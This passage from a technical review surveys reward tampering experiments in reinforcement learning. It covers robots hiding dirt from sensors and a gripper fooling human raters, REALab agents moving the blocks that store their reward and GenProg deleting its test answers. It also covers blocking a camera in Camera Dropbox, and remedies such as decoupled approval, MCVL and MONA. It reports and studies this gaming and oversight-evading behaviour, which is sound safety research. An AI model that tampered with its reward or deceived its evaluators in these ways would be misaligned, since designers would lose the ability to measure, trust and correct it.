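The DQN trained on the sensor for 500 episodes. In its final test it covered two dirty squares and delivered nothing, and its true reward had stayed near zero throughout training. Vacuuming dirt and taking it to the bin brings almost the same reading but takes longer. Covering takes one action per dirty square, whereas a robot that vacuums has to cross to the bin before it can vacuum a second time. With a discount factor of 0.95, a slower rise in the reading is worth less.

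The reading of 23 out of a maximum of 24 is less impressive than it looks, because a robot that never moves scores 20. The DQN gained three of the four possible points. Two covers account for two of them, and the third probably came from dirt that it vacuumed up and never delivered. The paper's tally for this episode gives a gain of only 2, which doesn't fit a final reading of 23, so one of the figures must be wrong.

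A robot acting at random would also cover dirt roughly once per episode, since it would choose the cover action on about one step in six and be on a dirty square for at most about four steps in 25. The two covers observed are not far above that, and they come from one test on one layout, with no number of training seeds reported. The experiment shows that a DQN can end up raising the reading without delivering anything, but it gives little evidence of how reliably this happens.

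Osei's remedy comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises reward while keeping a separate cost low. The robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it covers dirt, and another 1 if it ends the episode still carrying a load. Each unit of cost subtracts $\lambda = 2$ from the training reward, so covering dirt now brings a net loss of 1. The learner also received 20 episodes of honest demonstrations, which made up half of every training batch, and trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. It stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four units.

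An exact identity holds between the three quantities in this world:

$$\text{rise in sensor reading} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}$$

Each unit of dirt that the robot delivers adds 1 to the left side and 1 to the true reward. Each unit that it covers or fails to deliver adds 1 to the left side and 1 to the cost. If a designer could cap the cost at $K$, the true reward would be at least the rise in the reading minus $K$ in every episode. Osei proves this bound but does not train a robot with such a cap.

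The identity also shows how much the remedy assumes. Subtracting twice the cost from both sides shows that the total training reward, leaving aside the shaping, equals the true reward minus the cost. As Osei points out, the learner never receives the true reward itself, but someone who knew where to look has removed the deception from the number it does receive. The penalty requires a detector that notices every use of a rug, and a designer who had such a detector could have used it to correct the cheap sensor in the first place.

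It is also unclear how much the penalty achieved alone. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its true reward then fell back towards that of the baseline robot. This suggests that a penalty can make covering unattractive without leading the learner to the longer honest route. Osei reports no run with demonstrations but no penalty, which would have separated the two effects. The final robot's behaviour was also slightly imperfect. The tally shows a cost of 1 with no covers, so the robot must have ended the episode with a load on board.

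### A gripper in front of the camera

A human rater can take the place of the sensor. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on human judgements. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip in each pair, a neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned by reinforcement with the network's output as its reward. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared in the video to be holding it. The researchers then added visual cues to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

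The robot can learn this without knowing about cameras or raters. In some clips the gripper happens to line up with the object on the screen, and the rater prefers those clips. The network then predicts a higher reward for similar positions, and the robot moves into them more often. Although the network is a learned predictor of reward, it only supplies the robot's reward, and the robot does not use it to evaluate actions it has yet to try.

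The gripper example is anecdotal. Unlike the tomato and cleaning worlds, it has no separate measure of true reward, and there is no count of how many training runs ended this way. But it shows that a learner can alter what a person sees, and that the person may be sincerely trying to reward the right thing. Leike and colleagues warn that altered observations can remain a problem for a reward learned from human feedback, even after enough training.

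### Whether this counts as tampering

One can object that none of these learners tampers with anything. Each maximised the reward it was given, and if standing under a bucket increased that reward, the designer specified it badly. Leike and colleagues partly agree. They classify Tomato Watering as "reward gaming" and write that the agents are not at fault for their poor true scores, since nobody designed A2C or Rainbow to handle such problems.

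Several definitions in the literature do not make this distinction. DeepMind (2020) defined specification gaming as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the intended outcome, which covers both the bucket and the rug. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward ungameable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This definition depends only on the two returns, not on why they diverge. The observed reward in Tomato Watering fails the test because moving from the best honest policy to the bucket raises the observed return from about 15 to about 55 and cuts the true return to 5 or less.

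*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), however, keeps the categories separate, listing specification gaming and reward tampering as two of six kinds of reward hacking. Metoyer classifies resetting an agent's simulated needs as tampering with the reward function's input. By that standard, the bucket and rug examples are tampering too.

The choice of name matters because the remedies differ. The 2017 suite contains a gridworld version of the boat race, in which the agent gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction. According to the tests in the code, eight moves back and forth over one arrow earn the same observed reward as a full eight-move lap. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to move back and forth instead of completing laps. A reward for progress around the track would fix this.

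In the tomato example, the reward formula is correct whenever the observation is accurate. The designer could add a rule that cancels the reward on the bucket tile, but only after discovering what the tile does. More generally, a reward function that depends only on an observation gives the same reward to any two situations that produce the same observation. Changing the formula can't distinguish them, so the designer needs a better sensor or a second source of information.

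How much this limit matters depends on how convincing the deception is. The bucket displays 28 tomatoes in a room that has 13, and any reward above 0.26 reveals the deception, so a filter for implausibly high rewards would catch it. The rug would pass such a filter, because covering all the dirt produces the same final reading, 24, as removing it.

Leike and colleagues point to decoupled reinforcement learning, which they credit to Everitt and co-authors, as one way to get a second source. It lets the agent learn the reward of states other than the one it is in. An agent under the bucket could then receive a report on the tomatoes from somewhere with a clear view, and conflicting reports would help it discard the corrupt ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning offers no such check, since the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state.

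As with the rocks and diamonds, the learner's update does not reflect any of this. Suppose a second designer builds the same room without a bucket. Stepping on the corner tile switches on a display of 28 tomatoes, intended as decoration, and the reward function mistakenly includes an extra line that gives a reward of 0.56 to an agent on that tile. This room has a badly written reward function but involves no deception. The agent still receives the same boards and rewards as in the original room, so with the same random seeds, A2C and Rainbow would each make the same updates and learn the same policy as they did there.

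The objection is therefore right about the learner, but the designer still can't ignore the difference, just as a doctor can't ignore that a patient has unknowingly left the thermometer on a radiator. "Tampering" here describes an action's effect on a measurement, and an action can have that effect whether or not the agent is aware of it.

The cleaning robot illustrates the same point within a single policy. Covering dirt is tampering, because the dirt is still on the floor but hidden from the sensor. When the robot vacuums up dirt and never delivers it, the sensor correctly registers a clean square, and the fault is that the reward ignores the bin. Before the penalty, each behavior brought the robot a rise of 1, and its update treated them alike.

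The objection also reduces what the tomato result adds to the earlier grid with a corrupt square. As in that grid, the agent only stands where the reward is inflated, and the tomatoes come back into view as soon as it moves out from under the bucket. The rug, by contrast, stays where the robot put it and keeps raising the reading after the robot has left.

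## Learning to move or delete the things that store the reward

The cleaning robot's rug changes what the sensor detects, but the sensor's reading then reaches the learner intact. Most simulations guarantee this by passing the reward directly to the learning algorithm, so nothing the agent does in the simulated world can alter it on the way. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) describe a simulation they built without this protection. It consists of three-dimensional rooms in which the positions of objects on the floor store the reward, and the agent can push these objects or carry them off.

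### A reward stored in two blocks

The agent in REALab moves through rooms with walls, gates and buttons, sees them in first person, and has to collect apples. At each step, a component called the feedback provider computes the reward and writes it into a register, an object or group of objects whose position encodes a number. The learner reads its reward from the register. The register is usually a pair of blocks, a base and an offset, and the number is the distance between them along one axis of the room.

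To write a reward, the simulator moves the offset block to the right distance from the place where the base block originally stood. To read it, the simulator measures from wherever the base block stands now. If the agent has pushed the offset block by $d_o$ since the last write, and the base block by $d_b$ altogether, the observed reward is

$$\hat R = \dot R + d_o - d_b$$

Pushing the offset block corrupts only one reading, because the next write puts the block back in place. Nothing puts the base block back, so an agent that carries it 20 units in the negative direction adds 20 to every later reading in the episode. By comparison, a small apple in this task is worth 1.

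The agent can move the score register as well as the reward register. At each step, the feedback provider reads the agent's points from the score register and writes the increase since the previous step into the reward register. Moving the base block of the reward register raises the reward at every step, but a lasting shift in the score register raises it only once, because after that the current and previous scores are both too high by the same amount.

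The blocks stand in for a human rater. Kumar and colleagues use the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. Saying something that puts the user in a good mood just before one rating is like pushing the offset block, while getting the user hooked on games, which makes them easier to please from then on, is like moving the base block. Kumar and colleagues argue that a register can represent even a lasting change in someone's preferences, because the learner receives the same numbers whether the user's judgement has changed or something falsifies each judgement after the user makes it.

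A badly written reward function also can't explain tampering in REALab, because Kumar and colleagues assume that the feedback provider computes the right reward. Any gap between the true and observed reward therefore comes from the readings that go into the calculation or from changes to the result afterward.

### The Unlock Door experiment

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a REALab task called Unlock Door. A large room contains small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

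The learner was R2D2, which does Q-learning using a neural network with memory and trains on stored experience from many copies of the agent running in parallel. One version received its reward through the blocks. Another received the true reward directly, although the blocks were still in the room. Most agents in the study trained for 8 hours, or about 100 million steps, with 80 copies running at once. The version that relied on the blocks trained for 24 hours, or about 300 million steps at the same speed.

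Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. They tested each trained agent on 5,000 episodes. The agent with protected reward disturbed the blocks enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes. Its mean true return was 14.8, about the value of the large apple and five small ones. The agent that read its reward from the blocks tampered in 78% of episodes and had a mean true return of 1.0.

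Kumar and colleagues report that this second agent went straight to the blocks, carried them to new places, and ignored the apples. According to Uesato and colleagues, its returns were roughly 300 times those of the agent with protected reward. If this factor applies to whole episodes, the second agent's observed return was more than 4,000, while its true return was 1.

The tampering agent also gathered apples poorly in the 22% of episodes that did not count as tampering. Even if it earned all its true return in those episodes, it would have averaged only about 4.5 per episode, less than a third of what the protected agent earned. It may have spent some of them trying to move the blocks but not moving them far enough.

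This is the best evidence so far that trial and error can lead to a lasting change in what stores the reward. R2D2 does no planning, and the blocks were within reach throughout training. The protected agent's tampering rate of 6% provides a measured baseline, and the simulator computes the true return from its own record of the apples. R2D2's memory might retain where the blocks used to stand, whereas A2C and Rainbow could not have retained such information in the tomato world. But R2D2 uses its network only to estimate action values, and its training does not reward it for predicting what a push will do to a block.

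The behavior the agent had to learn was also simple. A figure that moves at random occasionally bumps into a block. Once it moves the base block, the agent keeps receiving high readings, which raise the Q-values of the push and the steps before it.

The main results average only two random seeds. Most agents varied by less than 3% between them, but the standard learner's tampering rate varied by 20% across three seeds. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the enormous observed returns, which made training unstable. Subtracting 20 points from the reported 78% would still leave 58%, nearly ten times the baseline. The standard learner also tampered on a second task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. It tampered in 68% of episodes and had a true return of 1.6, while the agent with protected reward tampered in 1% and had a true return of 14.1.

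A more serious limit is that the experimenters chose where to put the blocks. Kumar and colleagues expect the blocks' distance from the apples to be one of several factors that affect accidental tampering. The 78% therefore comes from a setup where the learner could come across tampering fairly easily, and we can infer little from it about a learner whose reward is harder to reach.

Keeping the reward out of the agent's reach works well for a video game or a robot in a laboratory, as the agent with protected reward shows. It is a less convincing solution when the reward is a person's opinion, because the agent may have to talk to that person to do its job. Uesato and colleagues also tried adding a penalty from a neural network trained to detect tampering, but it did not stop the agent from learning to tamper.

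### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Their own remedy leaves the blocks within the agent's reach but changes what the agent learns from. It starts with approval, a score a supervisor gives an action after considering its long-term effects. Because the score already accounts for these effects, the agent can set $\gamma$ to 0 and choose the action with the highest current approval.

Approval alone does not prevent tampering. Suppose the supervisor gives an approval of 1 to the job and 0 to tampering, but tampering adds 5 to the score the learner reads. The learner then reads 1 for the job and 5 for tampering, as in the two-action example, and learns to tamper in the same way.

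Decoupled approval breaks this link by independently drawing two actions from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the query. The update changes only the probability of the query. When the agent tampers, the extra 5 points go to whichever action it asked about.

Suppose the agent tampers on 5% of steps. In 19 out of 20 of those steps, it is asking about the job, which then receives a score of 6, so most accidental tampering reinforces honest work. Averaged over all steps, the job scores 1.25 and tampering scores 0.25. The gap is 1, the same as without corruption, and it doesn't depend on how often the agent tampers or how many points tampering adds.

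The proof for policy gradients takes only a few lines. Let $a$ be the action taken, $k$ the query and $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's honest approval of the query. The learner reads $\delta(s,k) + c$, where the corruption $c$ depends on the state that the world is in after $a$. With the learning rate left out, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k|s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k|s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k|s)\bigr]$$

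The last term splits into a product because $a$ and $k$ are independent, and so $c$ and $k$ are too. Its second factor is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k|s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k|s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k|s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The remaining term is the update the learner would have made with uncorrupted approval. If the agent had asked about the action it took, $k$ would equal $a$, so the corruption would depend on the query and the product would not split. The result holds only on average, and a very large $c$ still makes single updates very noisy.

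### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Independent sampling is not quite enough for Q-learning. Uesato and colleagues show this in a world with two actions. The supervisor gives the first an approval of 1 and the second an approval of 0, but taking the second adds 10 to the reading. While tampering has the higher entry in the Q-table, the agent tampers on almost every step, so nearly all readings are 10 too high. The entry for tampering stays near 10, while the entry for the approved action climbs slowly towards 11 because the agent seldom queries it.

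When that entry exceeds the other, the agent switches to the approved action and the corruption stops. The agent then asks about the approved action almost every time and reads an uncorrupted 1, so the entry for the approved action drops quickly. The entry for tampering hardly changes, because the agent seldom asks about tampering, and it is soon the higher of the two again. The two draws are independent at any one moment, but over the course of training the agent asks about tampering mostly during the periods when it is tampering.

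The correction divides each update by the probability of the query, so the entry for a rarely queried action changes more each time the agent asks about it. Both entries then change at the same average speed, and the gap between them converges to the true gap in approval. In 98 of 100 runs with random starting values, the corrected method kept the approved action ahead more than 80% of the time. The uncorrected method did so in 15 runs, and Q-learning on approval without decoupling did so in none.

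The policy-gradient version needs no such correction. It reached the same mark in 95 of 100 runs, and the other five started from values so unfavourable that the agent hardly explored. In a larger test, Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds with ten states and four actions each. Decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the approver's true return in all of them, while the same method without decoupling did so in 35%.

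### Decoupling in the room with the blocks

The table gives the results for Unlock Door. The policy-gradient learners are versions of PPO.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
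| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Most of the fall from 78% comes before any decoupling. An agent that maximises its approval at each step gets nothing extra for walking across the room towards a block. It gathers apples until its route passes close to a block, picks up the block to raise its score, and then goes back to the task. This also explains why the policy-gradient agent on approval tampered in 18% of episodes but still earned nearly as much true return as its decoupled counterpart.

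Decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12% with Q-learning and from 18% to 6% with policy gradients. Both drops are much larger than the variation between seeds, which was under 3%, though there were only two seeds. The 6% rate matches the baseline, and the theory gives no reason to expect a lower one. The supervisor scored the agent without regard to tampering, so the agent learned neither to seek out the blocks nor to avoid them.

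On Seek-Avoid, every agent trained on approval tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. This task doesn't test decoupling, because here the supervisor's scores themselves penalised tampering. The network that produced those scores had been trained with a penalty based on the true reward.

The approval signal is the most artificial part of the experiment. The score for each action was its Q-value minus the average over all actions, taken from the Q-network of the agent with protected reward. Anyone who had such a network would already have an agent that could do the task. The experiment therefore tests whether decoupling works when the approval is good, but not whether people could supply approval that good. Decoupling makes this harder because people have to judge an action without seeing what it leads to.

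The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every query. An assistant whose flattery made its user think more highly of flattery would violate this assumption, because the extra approval would go mainly to queries about flattery. Tampering that permanently fixed the reading at its maximum would also violate it, because the learner would have no differences in approval to learn from. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for many real settings and that even REALab doesn't strictly satisfy it. The low tampering rates therefore suggest that the method tolerates some violations. They suspect it will do so as long as the agent seldom chooses actions that raise their own scores.

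Later work has concentrated on where the approval comes from. *MONA* (2025) also combines short-sighted learning with far-sighted approval, and ranks ways of producing the approval by how much they depend on the outcome the agent achieves. At one extreme, the supervisor plays out the whole course of action in the real environment and scores the action by the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning and its incentives. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) builds the approval from two trained models, one estimating how likely an action is under the intended behaviour and the other how likely it is under the hacked behaviour. This is closer to what a designer without access to the true reward could do, but errors in either model become errors in the approval. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a more recent attempt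 at a remedy, cites REALab.

### A search that deleted the answers

Tampering can arise even without action values or a policy that updates towards reward. GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by artificial evolution. It makes many randomly altered copies of a program, runs each copy on a set of tests, and lets the copies that pass more tests produce more offspring. Each copy's score on the tests, called its fitness, plays the part of the reward. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that simply reordering, deleting or copying code already in the program is often enough to repair it, and that most of GenProg's repairs change only one or two lines.

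*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes a case in which a program's fitness depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the experimenters had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect fitness, but the experimenters inspected them by hand and found them still plainly broken. One program had deleted all the files of correct answers when it ran, and with the files missing, the test gave every program perfect fitness.

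*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's developers, gives an earlier and slightly different version. The test compared the program's output file with a trusted output file, and GenProg's "fix" was to delete the trusted file and output nothing. Weimer is also one of the 2018 collection's many co-authors, so the two accounts are not independent.

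GenProg has no model of the tests and no component that estimates future fitness, so it did not predict the effect of deleting the files. A random change produced a program that deleted them, and GenProg selected that program because it scored well.

GenProg also exploited its tests without tampering with them. When asked to repair a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Those tests were too weak from the start, whereas the comparison with the stored answers worked until a program deleted the answers.

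The deletion also differs from what the Q-learning agent, R2D2, did in REALab. R2D2 learned to move the blocks in episode after episode because this earned more reward than gathering apples. In the 2018 account, the program that deleted the files needed to run only once. The missing files gave every program the same perfect score, so the one that had deleted them had no advantage over those tested afterwards, and selection could no longer distinguish between them. Decoupled approval can't handle this extreme case, in which corruption wipes out the differences between scores instead of raising them all by the same amount.

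If the experimenters had restored the files before each test, a program would have had to delete them every time it ran, and selection would have favoured programs that did. Weimer's version is closer to this, because in it the deletion is part of the repair. Neither account includes the program's name or the number of runs.

The case is therefore good evidence that blind search can destroy the record its score depends on, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising. Random changes to a program can have effects well beyond its output if nothing confines it while it runs. Weimer lists other GenProg programs that shut down the command shell that had started them, used so much memory that the operating system killed GenProg, or sent the developers so many emails that their cloud provider suspected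 them of spamming.

Weimer suggests checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. These checks would catch many weak tests, but probably not this problem. None of the three programs deletes the answers, so a comparison that works while the file is there would pass all three checks. A simpler protection is to keep the answers where the program under test can't write to them, which is what REALab's designers did for the agent with protected reward.

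Automatic repair is still exposed to this problem. Le Goues and colleagues report that tests remain the standard way to guide it, including in newer methods based on machine learning.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) is about agents that rewrite the code that runs them. Each new version inherits the altered code, so one act of tampering can last and build up over many rounds, much as the missing files affected every program tested after the deletion. But an agent that can read this code may foresee what a change will do, so its tampering would not by itself be evidence of blind search.

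## Tampering that pays only after several steps

When the agent in REALab moves a block, its next reading is higher. Other kinds of tampering begin with a move that brings no immediate benefit. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld of Everitt and colleagues, stepping on a parameter square doesn't change the reward while the goal area is empty, because the parameter multiplies a count of zero. The benefit comes several moves later, once the goal area contains something to count.

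The map in the 2021 paper has one diamond and two rocks. The parameters initially reward rocks and penalize diamonds, and visiting the user corrects them. An honest agent visits the user, delivers the diamond and receives 1 per step from then on. An agent that avoids the user and steps once on the diamond's parameter square can deliver all three objects and receive 3 per step.

A model-free learner must learn a high value for stepping on the square, even though the reward never immediately follows that step.

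### When the delay is worth it

Suppose honest work earns 1 per step indefinitely. Tampering takes $k$ steps of preparation, which earn nothing, and then 2 per step for good. The two returns are

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \gamma^k\,\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$$

so tampering gives the higher return when $\gamma^k > 1/2$. If tampering multiplies the reward per step by $m$ instead of 2, the condition becomes $\gamma^k > 1/m$. The table gives the longest preparation that still pays.

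| Reward per step multiplied by | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 steps | 1 step | 9 steps |
| 2 | 6 steps | 13 steps | 68 steps |
| 10 | 21 steps | 44 steps | 229 steps |

The discount factor matters more than the size of the reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a tenfold reward justifies at most 21 steps of preparation, while at 0.99 a doubled reward justifies up to 68. A myopic learner gains nothing from any preparation.

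Finite episodes make long preparation less worthwhile, because the agent has less time to collect the higher reward. If an episode lasts 100 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the limit on preparation for a doubled reward falls from 68 steps to 37. But the intended task often needs unrewarded steps too, and then only the extra steps count against tampering. With a threefold reward, as in the rocks-and-diamonds map, the detour could take about 10 extra steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 109 at 0.99. The map is only a few squares across, so the detour is easily short enough at 0.99.

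### How the value travels back

The condition shows which policy is better, but a learner still has to find that policy. In this example, three unrewarded preparatory moves lead to a fourth that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All entries in the Q-table start at 0, $\eta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The table shows the entries after each of the first four times the agent happens to complete all four moves.

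| Trip | 1st preparatory move | 2nd preparatory move | 3rd preparatory move | Rewarded move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Eventually | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The first trip changes only the entry for the rewarded move. On the second trip, the entry for the third preparatory move also rises, because that move leads to a state that now has a value of 5. One-step Q-learning carries the value back by one move per trip, so the first of $k$ preparatory moves gets no credit until trip $k+1$. Each update only compares one entry with the reward and the value of the next state, and doesn't involve the route as a whole.

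Honest work slows this down, because the update uses the value of the best-rated action in the next state. Suppose each of the three preparatory states also offers an honest action worth 6, which the agent has already learned. At first, a preparatory move is worth only $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, the discounted value of starting the honest work one step later. The third preparatory move becomes worth more than honest work on the fourth trip, the second on the seventh and the first on the ninth.

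The agent therefore learns the tampering backwards, from the last move to the first. This also makes complete trips more likely as it learns. After the fourth trip, an agent that reaches the third preparatory state by accident will finish the sequence by taking its best-rated actions, so it needs only two accidents in a row instead of three.

Eligibility traces can shorten the process. The learner keeps a record of its recent moves and updates the entries for all of them whenever a reward differs from the prediction, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ for each step back. In the example without honest work, with $\lambda = 0.9$, the first trip would raise the entry for the first preparatory move to 2.66.

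But Christopher Watkins, who invented Q-learning, designed his version of traces to erase the record whenever the agent takes an action other than the one it rates best, because what follows is then no longer evidence about the best policy. Most of the actions in an accidental tamper are of this kind. In the example with honest work, the credit from the first trip would reach back no further than the third preparatory move.

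With experience replay, one trip can replace many, because the learner can train on the same four transitions repeatedly. Value reaches the first move only if the learner draws the rewarded transition, later draws the one before it, and so on back to the first. With a memory of 100,000 transitions and batches of 32 drawn at random, each of these draws takes 3,125 updates on average, so some value reaches the first move after about 12,500 updates, even if the agent doesn't tamper again in the meantime.

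REINFORCE uses the whole return, so a single lucky episode immediately makes the preparatory move more likely. The same update also strengthens every irrelevant action in that episode, and it can take many episodes to distinguish the useful moves from the irrelevant ones.

### Learners trained on rocks and diamonds

No learner was trained in the 2021 paper's gridworld. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes training learners in a version based on the puzzle game Baba Is You. Words on the grid set the rules, and the agent can push one of them so that rocks, rather than diamonds, give reward. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent gets the most reward by pushing the word first and then collecting rocks.

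A standard reinforcement learner quickly learned to tamper. It received more observed reward than the comparison agent but did much worse at collecting diamonds. The post doesn't give the standard agent's algorithm or the number of runs, so the result is weak evidence about how reliably trial and error produces tampering.

The comparison agent learned one value function for the number of diamonds in the goal area and another for the number of rocks, and at each step it acted on whichever one the word currently called for. This agent could still push the word by accident and then start collecting rocks. But it did not learn to tamper, because pushing the word doesn't bring more diamonds into the goal area and so doesn't raise the diamond value. The standard agent, by contrast, credits the push with the later reward from the rocks. Using separate value functions therefore removes the credit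 for tampering without changing exploration, but it requires the designer to tell the agent how the word determines the reward.

The choice of update rule may matter for such agents. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, naturally account for how a changed reward function will alter the agent's later behaviour, while Q-learning may not. SARSA updates an entry using the value of the action the agent actually takes next. After accidentally pushing the word, the agent collects rocks, so the value of pushing, measured in diamonds, falls and the agent learns to avoid the word. For the same reason, it might learn to avoid a user who wants to correct its reward. Q-learning updates as if the best diamond-collecting actions will follow, which should leave the agent indifferent to both the word and the user.

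*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* provides a better-documented test. In its version of the gridworld, each diamond in the goal area gives 1 per step and each rock takes 1 away. If the agent flips a switch, the observed reward for a rock becomes $+10$, but the true reward still favours diamonds. The learner was DDQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values. It trained first without the switch and then with it, on ten random seeds.

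The plain DDQN learned to tamper even though it started out behaving honestly. The comparison learner was identical except that it was trained on the true reward, so it gained nothing from the switch. This is good evidence that a model-free learner can learn the preparatory move in this gridworld, at least when the reward for tampering is ten times the honest reward.

The paper's remedy, MCVL, filters what enters the replay memory. If a transition brings an unexpected reward, MCVL trains two copies of the learner for a while, one with the transition and one without. It scores both copies using the learner's current estimates of reward and value, and keeps the transition only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. In rocks and diamonds, transitions that involved pushing rocks led to lower scores.

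Flipping the switch while there are no rocks in the goal area brings no unexpected reward, so the flip should pass through the filter. The filter only needs to catch the later reward, because without that reward in memory there is no value to carry back to the switch. However, scoring the copies requires simulating what each would do, and most of the experiments used the environment's true dynamics for this, so the filter relies on predictions that the learner cannot make.

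In another of the paper's gridworlds, a simpler filter that compared the policy just before and just after each update did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only when the learned values already favour the new behaviour, and by then the estimates used to judge the change favour it too. Because credit for tampering builds up gradually, no single update looks like a decision to tamper, which makes tampering hard to catch from inside the learner.

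The same paper also includes a task in which a simulated arm has to reach a target. The arm receives a one-off bonus of 50 if it stays within a small region for 15 frames in a row, which represents pressing a hidden button. The plain learner, a model-free method called TD3, learned to exploit the bonus. Because no single frame in the region earns the bonus, its value has to pass back through the earlier frames of the wait.

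### Blocking a camera

*MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, calls tampering that yields reward only after several steps a multi-step reward hack, meaning that at least two of its steps are necessary and none of them is enough alone. The paper studies one such hack in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld based on an idea that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015.

The agent moves on a grid, usually 4 by 4, that contains two boxes and has a hole in its bottom left corner. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole, and the episode ends as soon as the camera detects a box going in. Otherwise the episode ends after 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the true reward is 1 for the first box and $-1$ for each further one.

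An agent can earn more reward by first pushing one box into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera's view. It then pushes the other box into the hole, and the episode continues, so the agent can push in the first box as well. Placing the first box in the bottom row earns no reward and takes extra steps. But the total penalty for all 50 steps is only 0.5, so any detour that gets a second box into the hole before the episode ends increases the total reward.

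The camera determines when the agent can no longer earn reward, though it doesn't calculate the reward itself. Blocking the camera therefore tampers with an input to the process that limits the observed reward.

The paper's main results for this gridworld do not come from trial and error. They use value iteration, which starts with a value of 0 for every state and then repeats the update

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \Bigl( r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_{\text{old}}(s') \Bigr)$$

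for all states at once, where $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. After $M$ rounds, the values cover rewards up to $M$ steps ahead. Each round moves value back by one step, just as Q-learning does, but value iteration needs to know the rules of the grid and considers every action in every state. It finds the blocking strategy by calculation, without the agent ever having blocked the camera by accident.

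With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera. With a horizon of one step and approval for each action, it pushed a single box into the hole, as intended. The approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the task properly. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but a range of horizons still gave good performance without tampering.

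In a modified version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the more steps tampering took, and the longer the horizon could be before tampering appeared. This fits the $\gamma^k$ condition, with a sharp cut-off at $M$ steps instead of gradual discounting. The condition is hard to use in practice because a designer seldom knows how many steps the shortest way of tampering takes.

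Removing the approval shows that it makes the agent competent, while the short horizon keeps the agent from blocking the camera. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but short-sighted agents tampered less than they did with very noisy approval.

An appendix repeats the comparison using PPO, which learns from sampled episodes. On average over ten trials each, ordinary PPO converged on blocking the camera, while PPO with a one-step horizon and approval converged on delivering one box. Because PPO had no access to the rules of the grid, these runs show that trial and error can find tampering that prepares for later reward.

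The researchers then started one-step PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the blocking in about as many steps as one-step PPO had needed to learn the task from scratch. This rules out the explanation that short-sighted agents avoid tampering only because they never encounter it.

A short horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent won't tamper. The agent may take the first step of tampering because that step earns approval or reward for some other reason, and then find the remaining steps within its horizon. The approval-trained agents in REALab, which moved a block only when it lay near their route, came close to doing this. *MONA* also includes a small example in which looking two steps ahead leads to a lower total reward than looking one step ahead, so a shorter horizon doesn't always reduce observed reward.

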